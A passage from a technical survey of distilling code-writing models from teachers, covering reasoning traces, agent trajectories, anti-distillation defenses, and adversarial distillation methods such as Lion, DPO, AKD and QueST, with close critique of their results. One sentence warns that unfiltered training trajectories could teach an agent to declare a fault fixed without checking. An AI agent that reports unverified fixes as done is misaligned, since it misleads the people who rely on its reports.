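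In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) used a plain version of this procedure. Qwen3-14B answered 10,000 prompts, 3,000 of them programming problems, and Jiang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the unfiltered answers. Training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The student solved 91.5% of HumanEval+, compared with 98.8% for the teacher. Jiang estimates that copying a commercial model's abilities in this way takes a few thousand queries, costing tens of dollars.

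### Instruction–answer pairs

The early datasets paired requests with finished programs and differed mainly in where the requests came from, as *SCoder* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes. Code Alpaca used Self-Instruct, in which a model invents new tasks by imitating existing ones. WizardCoder used Evol-Instruct, which rewrites tasks to make them more complex. Both took their data from GPT-3.5. Magicoder used OSS-Instruct, which gives the model a snippet of open-source code and asks for a problem and solution based on it. The MagicoderS version learned from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. QueST later trained a model specifically to invent difficult problems.

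Small open models can now do much of the work that these projects paid to have GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do. Zhang and colleagues bought only 10,000 examples from commercial models and used them to teach Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write problems with solutions. They then ran two rounds in which the 14B model trained on its own best output, which they selected without relying on test runs. A scoring model rated each example on several aspects, and a filter then kept those that would change a model's parameters much as the commercial examples would.

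Fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 40,000 of the resulting pairs raised its HumanEval score from 47.6% to 70.1%. Its scores rose much less on the other three benchmarks, from 72.0% to 76.5% on MBPP, from 41.8% to 45.9% on BigCodeBench, and from 16.2% to 19.7% on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent contest problems. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.0% on LiveCodeBench. Training on short answers apparently helped the student far more with self-contained functions like those in HumanEval than with hard problems.

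Training on model-written pairs can also harm the student. When an untrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote the 40,000 pairs, the student's HumanEval score still rose to 60.4%, but its MBPP score fell from 72.0% to 64.7%.

### Reasoning traces

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on R1's output. R1 was built on a model with 671 billion parameters, and the smaller models have between 1.5 and 70 billion. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this fine-tuning worked better than training a small model with the reinforcement learning used to produce R1, and the two largest of the six outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics. Nvidia's OpenCodeReasoning, also from 2025, is a public collection of R1's answers to competitive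 programming problems that other developers can use to train small models in the same way.

Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, tested two of DeepSeek's distilled models on 100 problems from LiveCodeBench. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 88% and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71%. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an older and larger code model that doesn't write reasoning traces, solved 54%. On the 17 hardest problems, the 14-billion-parameter model solved ten, the 7-billion-parameter model solved six, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B solved two.

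The advantage is less clear when a model has to revise its work. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025) tests models over several turns, giving them feedback on each failed program in the form of execution results or comments like those of a novice or expert programmer. The 70-billion-parameter student made better use of execution results and novice comments than Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek had built it from, but worse use of expert comments. It also did worse on a score that rewards solving problems in fewer turns. The 32-billion-parameter student mostly did better than the model it was built from. Neither student was significantly better than other models overall. R1's traces show a model working alone, which may explain why students trained on them learned little about following an expert's advice.

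### Long reasoning can be too much for a small student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that student models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. They call this the small model learnability gap. Their remedy, Mix Distillation, combines long and short traces, or traces from larger and smaller teachers, and worked significantly better than training on either kind alone.

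*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites studies in which small students got much worse after even limited training on long reasoning, or did not gain from the strongest teacher. In other studies, researchers blended a teacher that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, and students usually learned most from an intermediate blend.

Learning from a teacher that reasons briefly can also make a student less accurate. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter teachers with almost identical accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%), one of which had received extra training to keep its reasoning short. Switching to that teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, possibly because the teacher skipped steps that the student still needed. The student learned from the teacher's preferences at each token during reinforcement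 learning, so the result may not apply directly to fine-tuning on finished text.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the student can follow each step. A small model may not be able to learn everything in a long trace, and it may need something that a very short trace leaves out. Most of this evidence comes from outside programming, but it gives developers good reason to test several trace lengths before assuming that the strongest teacher is best.

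### Changes in token probabilities

Fine-tuning on R1's traces also changes what a model is likely to write. In *Compressed Code*, Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2026) gave models an empty prompt and measured the total probability that the first token would be a programming keyword, such as `def` or `import`. The total was 0.143 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.0042 for DeepSeek's student of the same size, a fall of 97%. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, it fell from 0.142 to 0.0019. In the smaller pair, the probability of brackets, line breaks and other symbols rose from 0.125 to 0.725. Siniaev and colleagues suggest that distillation may damage the models' ability to write coherent code.

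That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement. People don't use code models with an empty prompt, and a model that has learned to reason before it programs would not normally start with a keyword. A similar drop occurred without R1, from a total of 0.121 for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B to 0.0003 for the version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions. The smaller pair is also mismatched, because DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialized in mathematics. That student predicted program outputs much better than Qwen2.5-Math in the tests by Spiess and colleagues, and DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student solved 88% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The probabilities do show that distillation changes much more of a model's behavior than the answers developers score.

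### Agent trajectories

Fixing a bug in a real software project takes many steps that the finished answer doesn't show. An agent works through a scaffold, a program that lets the model view files, edit them and run commands. The scaffold returns the results to the model until it submits its changes. The record of each run, called a trajectory, is often 32,000 tokens or longer, and a student model can learn from it.

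The standard test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. An agent resolves a report if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes how SWE-smith, a 2025 project, produced its trajectories. SWE-smith started with codebases whose tests all passed and inserted bugs that made some tests fail. A model wrote a report of each bug, the teacher (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) tried to fix it, and SWE-smith kept the trajectory if the tests passed again. Each trajectory cost about $0.52. A student built on Qwen 2.5-32B resolved 32.6% of the reports. But when Shen and colleagues trained the newer Qwen 3-32B on SWE-smith's data, it resolved 25.6%, hardly more than the 24.4% without that training.

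Their own method, SERA, comes from the Allen Institute for AI and needs no tests. It works as follows:

1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction, such as that there is a problem of a certain type related to it. The type comes from a list of 51. The teacher explores the project and makes a change.
2. The teacher turns the record of that work into a description of the change, written like a request on a real project.
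3. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change.
4. A program compares the two sets of edited lines, $P_1$ from the first attempt and $P_2$ from the second, by computing

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

A value of 1 means the second attempt contains every line of the first, and 0 means it contains none. Developers can keep only trajectories that score above a chosen threshold.

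The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher resolves | Student resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3-32B | GLM-4.6 | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3-8B | GLM-4.6 | 60.8% | 31.7% |

GLM-4.6's resolve rate was ten points higher than GLM-4.5-Air's, but using it as the teacher instead raised a 32-billion-parameter student's rate by only three points and did not improve an 8-billion-parameter student's. This fits the finding that small students don't always benefit from stronger teachers. The larger student benefited from the stronger teacher only when there was a lot of training data.

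Shen and colleagues spent about $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, on generating data and training a student that beat earlier models whose code and data were fully public. They estimate that reaching the same score would cost 57 times as much with SWE-smith and 26 times as much with reinforcement learning. Both ratios rely on curves fitted to smaller training runs.

SERA's students learned less about working with long contexts. At 32,000 tokens, the longest context in SERA's training, the best student did about as well as Devstral-Small-2, an open model with 24 billion parameters. At 64,000 tokens, the student resolved 54.2% of tasks, while Devstral-Small-2 resolved 59.1%.

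A student can match its teacher on a narrow task. Training a student on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a large web framework, cost $1,300. The student then resolved 52.2% of the Django reports, while its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, resolved 51.2%. On Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, the student resolved 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%. Students trained on general data did not match the teacher on Django, even with twice as many examples.

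Surprisingly, students trained on trajectories with $r = 0$ scored as well as those trained only on exact reproductions, in tests with up to 7,400 trajectories. Shen and colleagues suggest that students can still learn from a failed attempt how to search a project and turn an intention into an edit. But they measured only how many reports each student resolved. Unfiltered trajectories could teach careless habits, such as declaring a fault fixed without checking, which this score might not reveal.

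### Whether the student works like its teacher

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared SWE-agent-LM-32B, the student from the SWE-smith project, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison covered 498 of the student's trajectories and 284 of the teacher's, all on SWE-bench and in the same scaffold. After reducing each trajectory to a sequence of actions, such as reading a file or running a test, Oderinwale measured how much two agents differ in their use of actions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

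$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(q_2 \,\|\, m)}{2}, \qquad m = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two agents' distributions over actions, and $m$ is their average. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no action has positive probability under both.

It was 0.25 between student and teacher, about half the 0.52 between different generations of the same model family. Creating a new file and then running a test was the pair of actions that most distinguished both the student and the teacher from other agents. The teacher overused this pair by a factor of 9.7 and the student by 6.0.

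The student seems to have copied its teacher's way of working more successfully than its results, though its behaviour still differed. Its entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices over more actions, was 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's. The student therefore relied more on a few actions, and a classifier could identify its trajectories more easily than those of most other agents. The teacher, Claude 3.7, resolved 50.7% of its tasks in Oderinwale's data, while the SWE-smith student resolved 32.6% in the table compiled by Shen and colleagues, though the two figures come from different set-ups.

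Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, because the student's successful trajectories shared more of the teacher's patterns than its failed ones did. The figures were 0.204 for successes and 0.193 for failures, a difference too small to be strong evidence. The study also has no trajectories from Qwen 2.5-32B before it was trained on SWE-smith's data, so some of the resemblance may have existed already. Counting actions also cannot show whether the student ran a test for a good reason or because its teacher usually ran one at that point.

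### Altered answers and withheld reasoning

Companies that sell access to a model may want to stop others from distilling it. Jiang used the Qwen models described above to test nine ways of altering the teacher's answers before the student learned from them. Results for five of the students appear below, with the effect of each alteration on the teacher's own coding score. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

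| Student's training data | Student on MATH-500 | Student on HumanEval+ | Fall in teacher's HumanEval+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered answers | 67.8% | 91.5% | none |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 11.7% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.4% |
| Cut to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | none |

Removing the reasoning halved the student's mathematics score, but no alteration had a clear effect on its coding. The HumanEval+ scores differ by at most six problems out of 164, which could be chance. Jiang's explanation is that a finished program already shows how to solve the problem, whereas a bare answer such as "42" does not.

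The experiment is a weak test of that explanation because removing the reasoning meant different things for mathematics and code. Jiang deleted the derivation from the mathematics solutions, leaving the final number, but deleted only the explanatory comments from the code, leaving the program. The teacher also ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so there was no long trace to withhold. A fairer counterpart to the mathematics test would be to train students on R1's programs with and without the traces that preceded them.

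Most of the "deliberately wrong" code also seems to have worked. Replacing 30% of the teacher's answers should have affected about 49 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, but only about two more programs failed. Jiang notes that the teacher often wrote working code even when asked for a wrong answer. This result therefore provides little evidence about whether a student can learn from broken programs. The paraphrasing result is more informative, because rewriting broke about one in ten of the teacher's programs and the student's score barely changed.

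Another problem is that Jiang divides each student's score by that of the student trained on unaltered answers. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already solve most of HumanEval+ before distillation, all the students would score about the same even if they had learned nothing about code. The results show that altering the answers did not reduce coding scores, but they do not show that coding ability transferred almost completely.

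Although paraphrasing failed, other kinds of rewriting can make reasoning traces harder to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) had a model write good mathematical reasoning and then rewrite it to make it harder to learn from. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse after training on the rewritten traces. Asking the teacher for obscure reasoning from the start had almost no effect, with students staying within 3% of those trained on clean traces. The experiments did not test whether targeted rewriting would also harm a student's coding.

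### Reworded problems and altered code

The clearest way to test whether a student copes with unfamiliar wording as well as its teacher is to give both models the same problems before and after rewording. *Asking Back* (2026) did this for a watermark, a habit trained into a teacher so that its owner can recognise copies. When prompts were paraphrased, the teacher showed the stronger version of the habit in 60% of cases, down from 91%. Its students also kept the habit, but those from some model families lost more of it than the teacher had. Comparing the two models in this way separates the weakness a student inherits from the weakness it adds. For coding, most of the evidence comes from tests of only the teacher or only the student.

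*TREAT* (2025) tested models on code with behaviour-preserving changes and misleading comments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.1% on the original code and lost between 1.5% and 5.9%, depending on the change. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which don't reason at length, lost more than 20% on average. Three models distilled from R1 lost 2%, 7% and 11% of their starting accuracy when Spiess and colleagues renamed variables. Two of the three may therefore be more fragile than R1, but the tests used different code and changes.

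For the student models, Roh and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the 100 LiveCodeBench problems in several ways. One version told the problem as a story, and another changed its setting, so an array of numbers became a shop's daily revenue. The overall accuracy they report doesn't match their breakdown by difficulty. The table gives both, with the breakdown weighted by the number of problems at each level (33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard).

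| Change to the problems | 7B student, summary | 7B student, breakdown | 14B student, summary | 14B student, breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% | 88% | 88% |
| Told as a story | 83% | 67% | 91% | 81% |
| Presented as a game | 73% | 53% | 87% | 69% |
| Changed examples | 71% | 51% | 84% | 69% |
| Irrelevant constraints added | 65% | 42% | 84% | 68% |
| Different setting | 58% | 37% | 76% | 54% |

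In one set of figures, a story raises the smaller student's score, and in the other it lowers it slightly. In both sets, a new setting lowers scores the most, by about the same number of points for the two students. Some of that drop may come from errors in the rewriting, because a student marked wrong may have correctly solved the problem as rewritten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well each version preserved the logic of the original, and gave the new settings an average of 7.1 out of 10 and the added constraints 3.8.

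Students trained on short answers are fragile too. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, tested six models, including a 7-billion-parameter Magicoder, on altered problems in Java, C++ and JavaScript. The alterations were small changes a careless user might make, such as misspelling `greatestCommonDivisor` as `grewtestCommonDivisor`. Every model lost accuracy in every language, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Having another model repair the altered descriptions helped only slightly and sometimes made results worse. The study did not test Magicoder's teacher, so the loss can't be attributed to distillation.

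R1's low losses may not extend to every student that learns to reason. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) ran six code models with and without written reasoning on altered task descriptions, and found that whether reasoning helped depended on the model, the task and the kind of change. Reasoning can help a model work out what a badly worded task means, but each extra step can also introduce an error. In one case, irregular capital letters led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to abandon its original plan for a scheduling problem and write a different program.

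The teacher-text procedure could include training for robustness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes distillation methods that train the student on both clean and altered inputs, or that use a teacher already trained to resist such changes. For code, a developer could reword each problem several times and pair every version with the same tested program. This would take little extra compute, because the teacher has to solve each problem only once. The developer would also need to check that the rewording had not changed the task, as it often did in the rewritten LiveCodeBench problems.

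## Adversarially generated problems for training students, 2023 to 2026

Most developers who train students on a teacher's text fix the list of problems before training starts. The list may contain thousands of problems the student can already solve and only a few of the kind it gets wrong. Adversarial distillation adds a feedback loop in which developers train the student, find problems it still does badly on, and have a model write more like them.

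"Adversarial" has a different meaning here than in the attacks on classifiers described earlier. Those attacks alter an input in ways that should not change the right answer, while adversarial distillation produces new problems with new answers. A student can therefore get better at difficult problems without becoming more robust.

### Lion's search for hard instructions

Researchers first used such loops with image classifiers, generating images on which teacher and student disagreed. Those methods needed the teacher's parameters or gradients, which the makers of commercial language models keep private. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, built a loop that needs only written answers from ChatGPT. Their students were versions of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training began with 52,000 instructions from an earlier project, Alpaca, and each round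 had three stages:

1. Imitation: ChatGPT answers the current instructions, and the student trains on its answers.
2. Discrimination: teacher and student both answer every instruction collected so far. ChatGPT scores the two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, then scores them again in the opposite order. An instruction counts as hard if the teacher's average score is at least one point higher.
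3. Generation: ChatGPT writes 6,000 new instructions, half of them modelled on hard ones and half on easy ones. A filter removes any that overlap heavily with existing instructions.

Three rounds brought the total to 70,000 examples, took about 450,000 requests to ChatGPT, and cost nearly $900. The instructions identified as hard in the first round were mostly complex tasks such as mathematics and programming.

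GPT-4 rated the larger Lion student's answers to 80 general questions at 98% of ChatGPT's quality. The student was much further behind on multiple-choice reasoning tests. It scored 34.2% on AGIEval, which uses questions from standardized exams, and 36.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, while ChatGPT scored 47.2% and 48.9%. Lion did better on both than Vicuna-13B, another instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, which scored 29.3% and 23.3%.

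Lion and Vicuna learned from different data, so comparing them can't show whether targeting hard instructions helped. Jiang and colleagues ran a better test by changing only the mix of new instructions. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 32.0% on BIG-Bench Hard with an equal mix of hard and easy instructions, 30.8% with hard ones alone, and 24.3% with easy ones alone. Hard instructions clearly helped, but the student also benefited from some easy ones, which the researchers had included to stop it from forgetting what it already knew.

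The Lion paper also notes that Lion had no safety training of its own and could learn to avoid harmful behaviour only by imitating ChatGPT. None of its three test sets measures how well that worked.

### Direct preference optimization

Lion's student learns only from good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that also uses worse answers. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $c$ and a rejected answer $r$. In the original method, both answers come from the same model, and people decide which is better.

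The established way to use such judgements was to train a separate reward model to predict them, then apply reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward. A KL penalty with strength $\beta$ kept the model close to its starting point, the reference model. For any reward $R$, the best model under that penalty is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

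where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore do without a reward model and use the implicit reward of the model in training, $p_\theta$:

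$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,c) - R(x,r)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Before training, $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen program by 40 and lowers that of the rejected one by 60. The rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, their difference is 1.0, and the loss is 0.31. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(R(x,r) - R(x,c))$. In this example the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well.

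The implicit reward measures how training has changed the probability of an answer. Whether a higher reward means a better program depends on how reliable the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are.

### How Adversarial Knowledge Distillation works

Oulkadda and Perez (2025), in *AKD*, combined DPO with a loop like Lion's to train small code models. Adversarial Knowledge Distillation works as follows:

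1. The teacher divides a Python topic into subtopics and writes exercises on each. To vary them, it sets each exercise in the work of some profession, such as a chef or an architect. Most exercises ask for a function to be completed, as in HumanEval, and a few describe the task in ordinary language, as in MBPP.
2. Teacher and student both solve every exercise. The teacher's answer receives the label "chosen" and the student's the label "rejected".
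3. DPO trains the student on these pairs.
4. For each exercise $p$, a program computes the reward margin, $M(p) = R(c) - R(r)$. It then draws exercises from the batch $B$ with probability

$$P(p) = \frac{\exp(-M(p))}{\sum_{p' \in B} \exp(-M(p'))}$$

5. The teacher writes new exercises based on the ones drawn, and the process returns to step 2.

If three exercises have margins of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, the exponentials of the negated margins are 0.82, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, so the exercise with the smallest margin is about six times as likely to seed the next round as the one with the largest. The targeting is weaker when the margins are closer together. If the smallest and largest differed by only 0.5, the ratio would be 1.65 to 1.

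When Oulkadda and Perez asked the teacher for exercises similar to the seeds, they got small sets that were too much like the originals. They therefore used three other prompts. Suppose the seed asks for the average of a list of numbers:

- The incremental prompt asks for more edge cases and greater complexity. A new exercise might include missing values and lists within the list.
- The opposite prompt asks for a task that breaks an assumption of the original. The numbers might arrive one at a time, with no room to store them.
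- The deceptive prompt asks for a task that looks simple but has a hidden complication. An exercise might ask for the average of several compass bearings, where 350° and 10° average to 0° and not 180°.

The method's description also includes a formula for each prompt. The formula for the incremental prompt is $D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{hard}} + \Delta D$, meaning that the new exercise should be slightly harder than the hardest old one. But the teacher receives only a written instruction to add complexity, and nothing in the prompt measures difficulty, so the new exercises could be much too hard or no harder than before.

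### Results for five teacher–student pairs

The teachers had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the students 1 or 1.3 billion. Training used LoRA. The table shows each student's score in per cent after training, with the change in points in brackets.

| Teacher | Student | Training tokens | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 million | 36.5 (+3.6) | 29.2 (0.0) | 41.5 (+8.7) | 34.9 (+6.9) |
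| Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-1.5 | 6.4 million | 39.0 (+3.1) | 31.0 (+1.0) | 53.9 (−1.1) | 43.9 (−0.8) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Phi-1.5 | 1.1 million | 38.2 (+2.3) | 31.7 (+1.7) | 52.9 (−2.1) | 43.3 (−1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7 million | 34.7 (+1.8) | 32.3 (+3.2) | 32.5 (−0.3) | 28.0 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 million | 30.4 (−2.5) | 28.0 (−1.2) | 34.7 (+1.9) | 29.9 (+1.9) |

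HumanEval scores rose for four of the five pairs, and MBPP scores fell for three. Most of the exercises had the same form as HumanEval problems, so some students may have gained mainly from practice with that form. The exception on HumanEval was the pair of Llama models. Oulkadda and Perez suggest that this student had little left to learn because Meta had already distilled it from larger Llama models.

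All the HumanEval changes are small. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the gains of 1.8 to 3.6 points mean three to six more problems solved. A score of about 35% on a test of this length has a standard error of nearly four points. Comparing a student with its earlier version on the same problems removes some of that uncertainty, but each pair has only one score, with no repeated runs to show how much it varies.

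In the first pair, the student solved six more HumanEval problems after training, but no more than before on HumanEval+, which has longer, stricter tests. The number of its programs that passed the HumanEval tests but failed the HumanEval+ tests therefore doubled, from six to twelve.

The same student gained 8.7 points on MBPP, the best result in the table, and kept most of that gain on MBPP+. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, scored only 39.6% on HumanEval, which is odd because DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the harder LiveCodeBench problems used by Roh and colleagues. A length limit may explain the difference. During data generation, the teacher's solutions were limited to 512 tokens, like the student's, and a reasoning model can easily use more than that before it starts to write code.

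### What the adversarial rounds add

The gains in the table could come from the teacher's answers, the preference pairs or the choice of exercises. Oulkadda and Perez made two comparisons that help separate these causes.

In the first, Llama-3.2-1B learned from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in different ways. AKD brought it to 38% on HumanEval. So did ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,600 exercises with only the teacher's answers, and fine-tuning on about 5,000 problems from APPS, an existing collection. The generated exercises were thus about as useful as three times as many existing problems. Adding the student's own "rejected" answers made no measurable difference, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that AKD outperforms standard fine-tuning.

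The second comparison gave ordinary DPO all the exercises at once, while AKD introduced them in rounds of increasing difficulty. Ordinary DPO reached 35% and AKD 38%. The text reports a gain of four percentage points, but the table shows three, which is about five problems and within sampling error. Fine-tuning had also reached 38% without any special order, so the adversarial rounds may only have made up for a weakness of DPO in this setting.

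The 38% figure is uncertain because the main table lists 34.7% for the same teacher and student. If 34.7% is correct, AKD did no better than ordinary DPO and worse than fine-tuning.

Neither comparison tests the central idea that small margins identify the exercises worth building on. Testing this would require a student whose new exercises come from randomly chosen seeds, with everything else the same. AKD worked best at first and got worse as the loop repeated, so Oulkadda and Perez limited the number of rounds.

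They also tried the trained student as an assistant in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. This is faster when the two models' probabilities are similar, so it indirectly tests how closely the student imitates its teacher. They found no improvement. Both models had to divide text into tokens in the same way, so they could only test pairs from the same family. A student may learn little from a teacher in its own family, as the drop in HumanEval scores for the two Llama models suggests.

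### What a small reward margin means

Oulkadda and Perez take a small margin to mean that the student has trouble telling a correct solution from an incorrect one. But AKD never runs the programs, and the method counts the teacher's answer as better because the teacher wrote it.

That assumption often fails with teachers of this size. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 61.6% of problems and Llama-3.2-1B solved about 33% before training. If their successes were independent, the teacher would be right and the student wrong in only 41% of pairs. Both would be right in 20% and both wrong in 26%. In the remaining 13%, only the student would be right, so the labels would be backwards. In practice, a small model mostly solves problems that a larger one also solves, so fewer labels would be backwards and more pairs would contain two correct or two incorrect programs.

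The margin can easily be small when the teacher and student both write correct programs. If they write exactly the same program, their rewards are equal and the margin is 0, however good the program is. AKD would then treat the exercise as a weakness and give it a high chance of seeding the next round, even though the student has already mastered it.

Pairs with negative margins are even more likely to be mislabeled. A negative margin means that training has made the "rejected" answer relatively more likely, possibly because the student's program was the correct one. Large margins are ambiguous too. Every chosen answer comes from the teacher and every rejected answer from the student, so the student can widen the margin by learning to prefer the teacher's comments and variable names. The DPO loss directly rewards the rising margins that Oulkadda and Perez present as evidence of better reasoning.

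Some independent evidence supports training on pairs with small margins. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit-reward gaps from four general preference datasets. In more than two thirds of comparisons, models trained on this subset did better than models trained on all the data. DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller gaps.

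Qi and colleagues measure the gaps with a model that has already learned from preference data and is usually not the model they go on to train. A small gap therefore means that the two answers score similarly under a model already trained on preferences. AKD instead computes margins from the student itself, partway through training. Qi and colleagues describe negative gaps as undesirable because they suggest a reversed preference, but their ranking, like AKD's formula, places such pairs first.

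Small students may also be unable to learn from the hardest examples. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measured the difficulty of preference pairs by validation loss and found that the most difficult pairs made results worse. Larger models could benefit from harder pairs than smaller ones could. AKD's students were among the smallest code-writing models in use, and the method has no step that removes exercises too hard for them.

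### AKD's claims about robustness and security

The abstract of *AKD* describes the method as a way to improve robustness, reliability and security, but the experiments measure only whether programs pass tests. Oulkadda and Perez use EvalPlus to check robustness against subtle programming errors, but its extra tests only examine the same program more thoroughly. Measuring resistance to irrelevant changes would have required rewording the problems and testing whether the student still solved them, and measuring security would have required tests that attack the finished programs.

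They do acknowledge that a lack of computing power restricted them to small datasets and to fine-tuning existing models, and they expect better results with more data. They also propose using compiler feedback to improve the generated exercises. That would remove malformed programs, but a program that compiles can still give wrong answers. Running both models' programs on tests would address the larger problem, since AKD could then label each pair by the results and drop pairs whose programs do equally well.

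### QueST measures difficulty by running programs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QueST*, used disagreement between programs as a measure of difficulty. If a model writes eight programs for a problem and all eight give the same outputs, the problem is probably easy. If the outputs differ, it is probably hard. For $N$ programs and $T$ test inputs, with $m_t$ programs giving the most common output on input $t$, the difficulty is

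$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m_t}{N}$$

If six of eight programs agree on one input and four of eight agree on another, the average agreement is 0.625, so the difficulty is 0.375.

They used this measure to train a model to write hard problems. They first extracted the concepts, such as prime factorization, from about 25,000 human-written contest problems. They then linked concepts that occurred together into a network, with stronger links between those found together in difficult problems. A random walk through the network picked a combination of concepts, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight problems based on it. GPT-4o supplied test inputs and eight solutions for each problem, a program computed the difficulty, and they kept only the hardest of the eight problems. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the problems they kept made it better at writing hard ones.

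Hu and colleagues checked the difficulty measure before relying on it. From 50,000 generated problems they selected sets of 3,000, trained a student on a teacher's answers to each set, and tested it on LiveCodeBench. The student scored 39.3% after training on the hardest set, 36.3% on a random set and 32.4% on the easiest. The answers to hard problems were longer, so the student had more text to learn from, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Problems of medium difficulty had answers of almost the same length as the hardest ones (14,100 tokens on average, against 14,200), yet the student trained on them scored only 36.4%.

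In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B-A22B answered 100,000 generated problems, and an 8-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned from the answers. For comparison, a second copy of the student learned from 112,000 answers to 28,000 human-written problems, and a third learned from both sets. The table shows the percentage of problems each solved on LiveCodeBench and on USACO, a set of problems from a programming olympiad.

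| Model | LiveCodeBench | USACO |
|---|---|---|
| Student, human-written problems | 56.5 | 41.3 |
| Student, generated problems | 59.4 | 43.5 |
| Student, both | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 65.6 | 56.2 |

The best student matches DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench but is six points behind on USACO, so the claim that it matches R1 is only partly correct. Training on generated problems worked somewhat better than training on repeated answers to human-written ones, and combining the two worked best. The student trained only on generated problems takes more compute to run because its responses are much longer, averaging about 34,000 tokens compared with 23,000 for the student trained on human-written problems.

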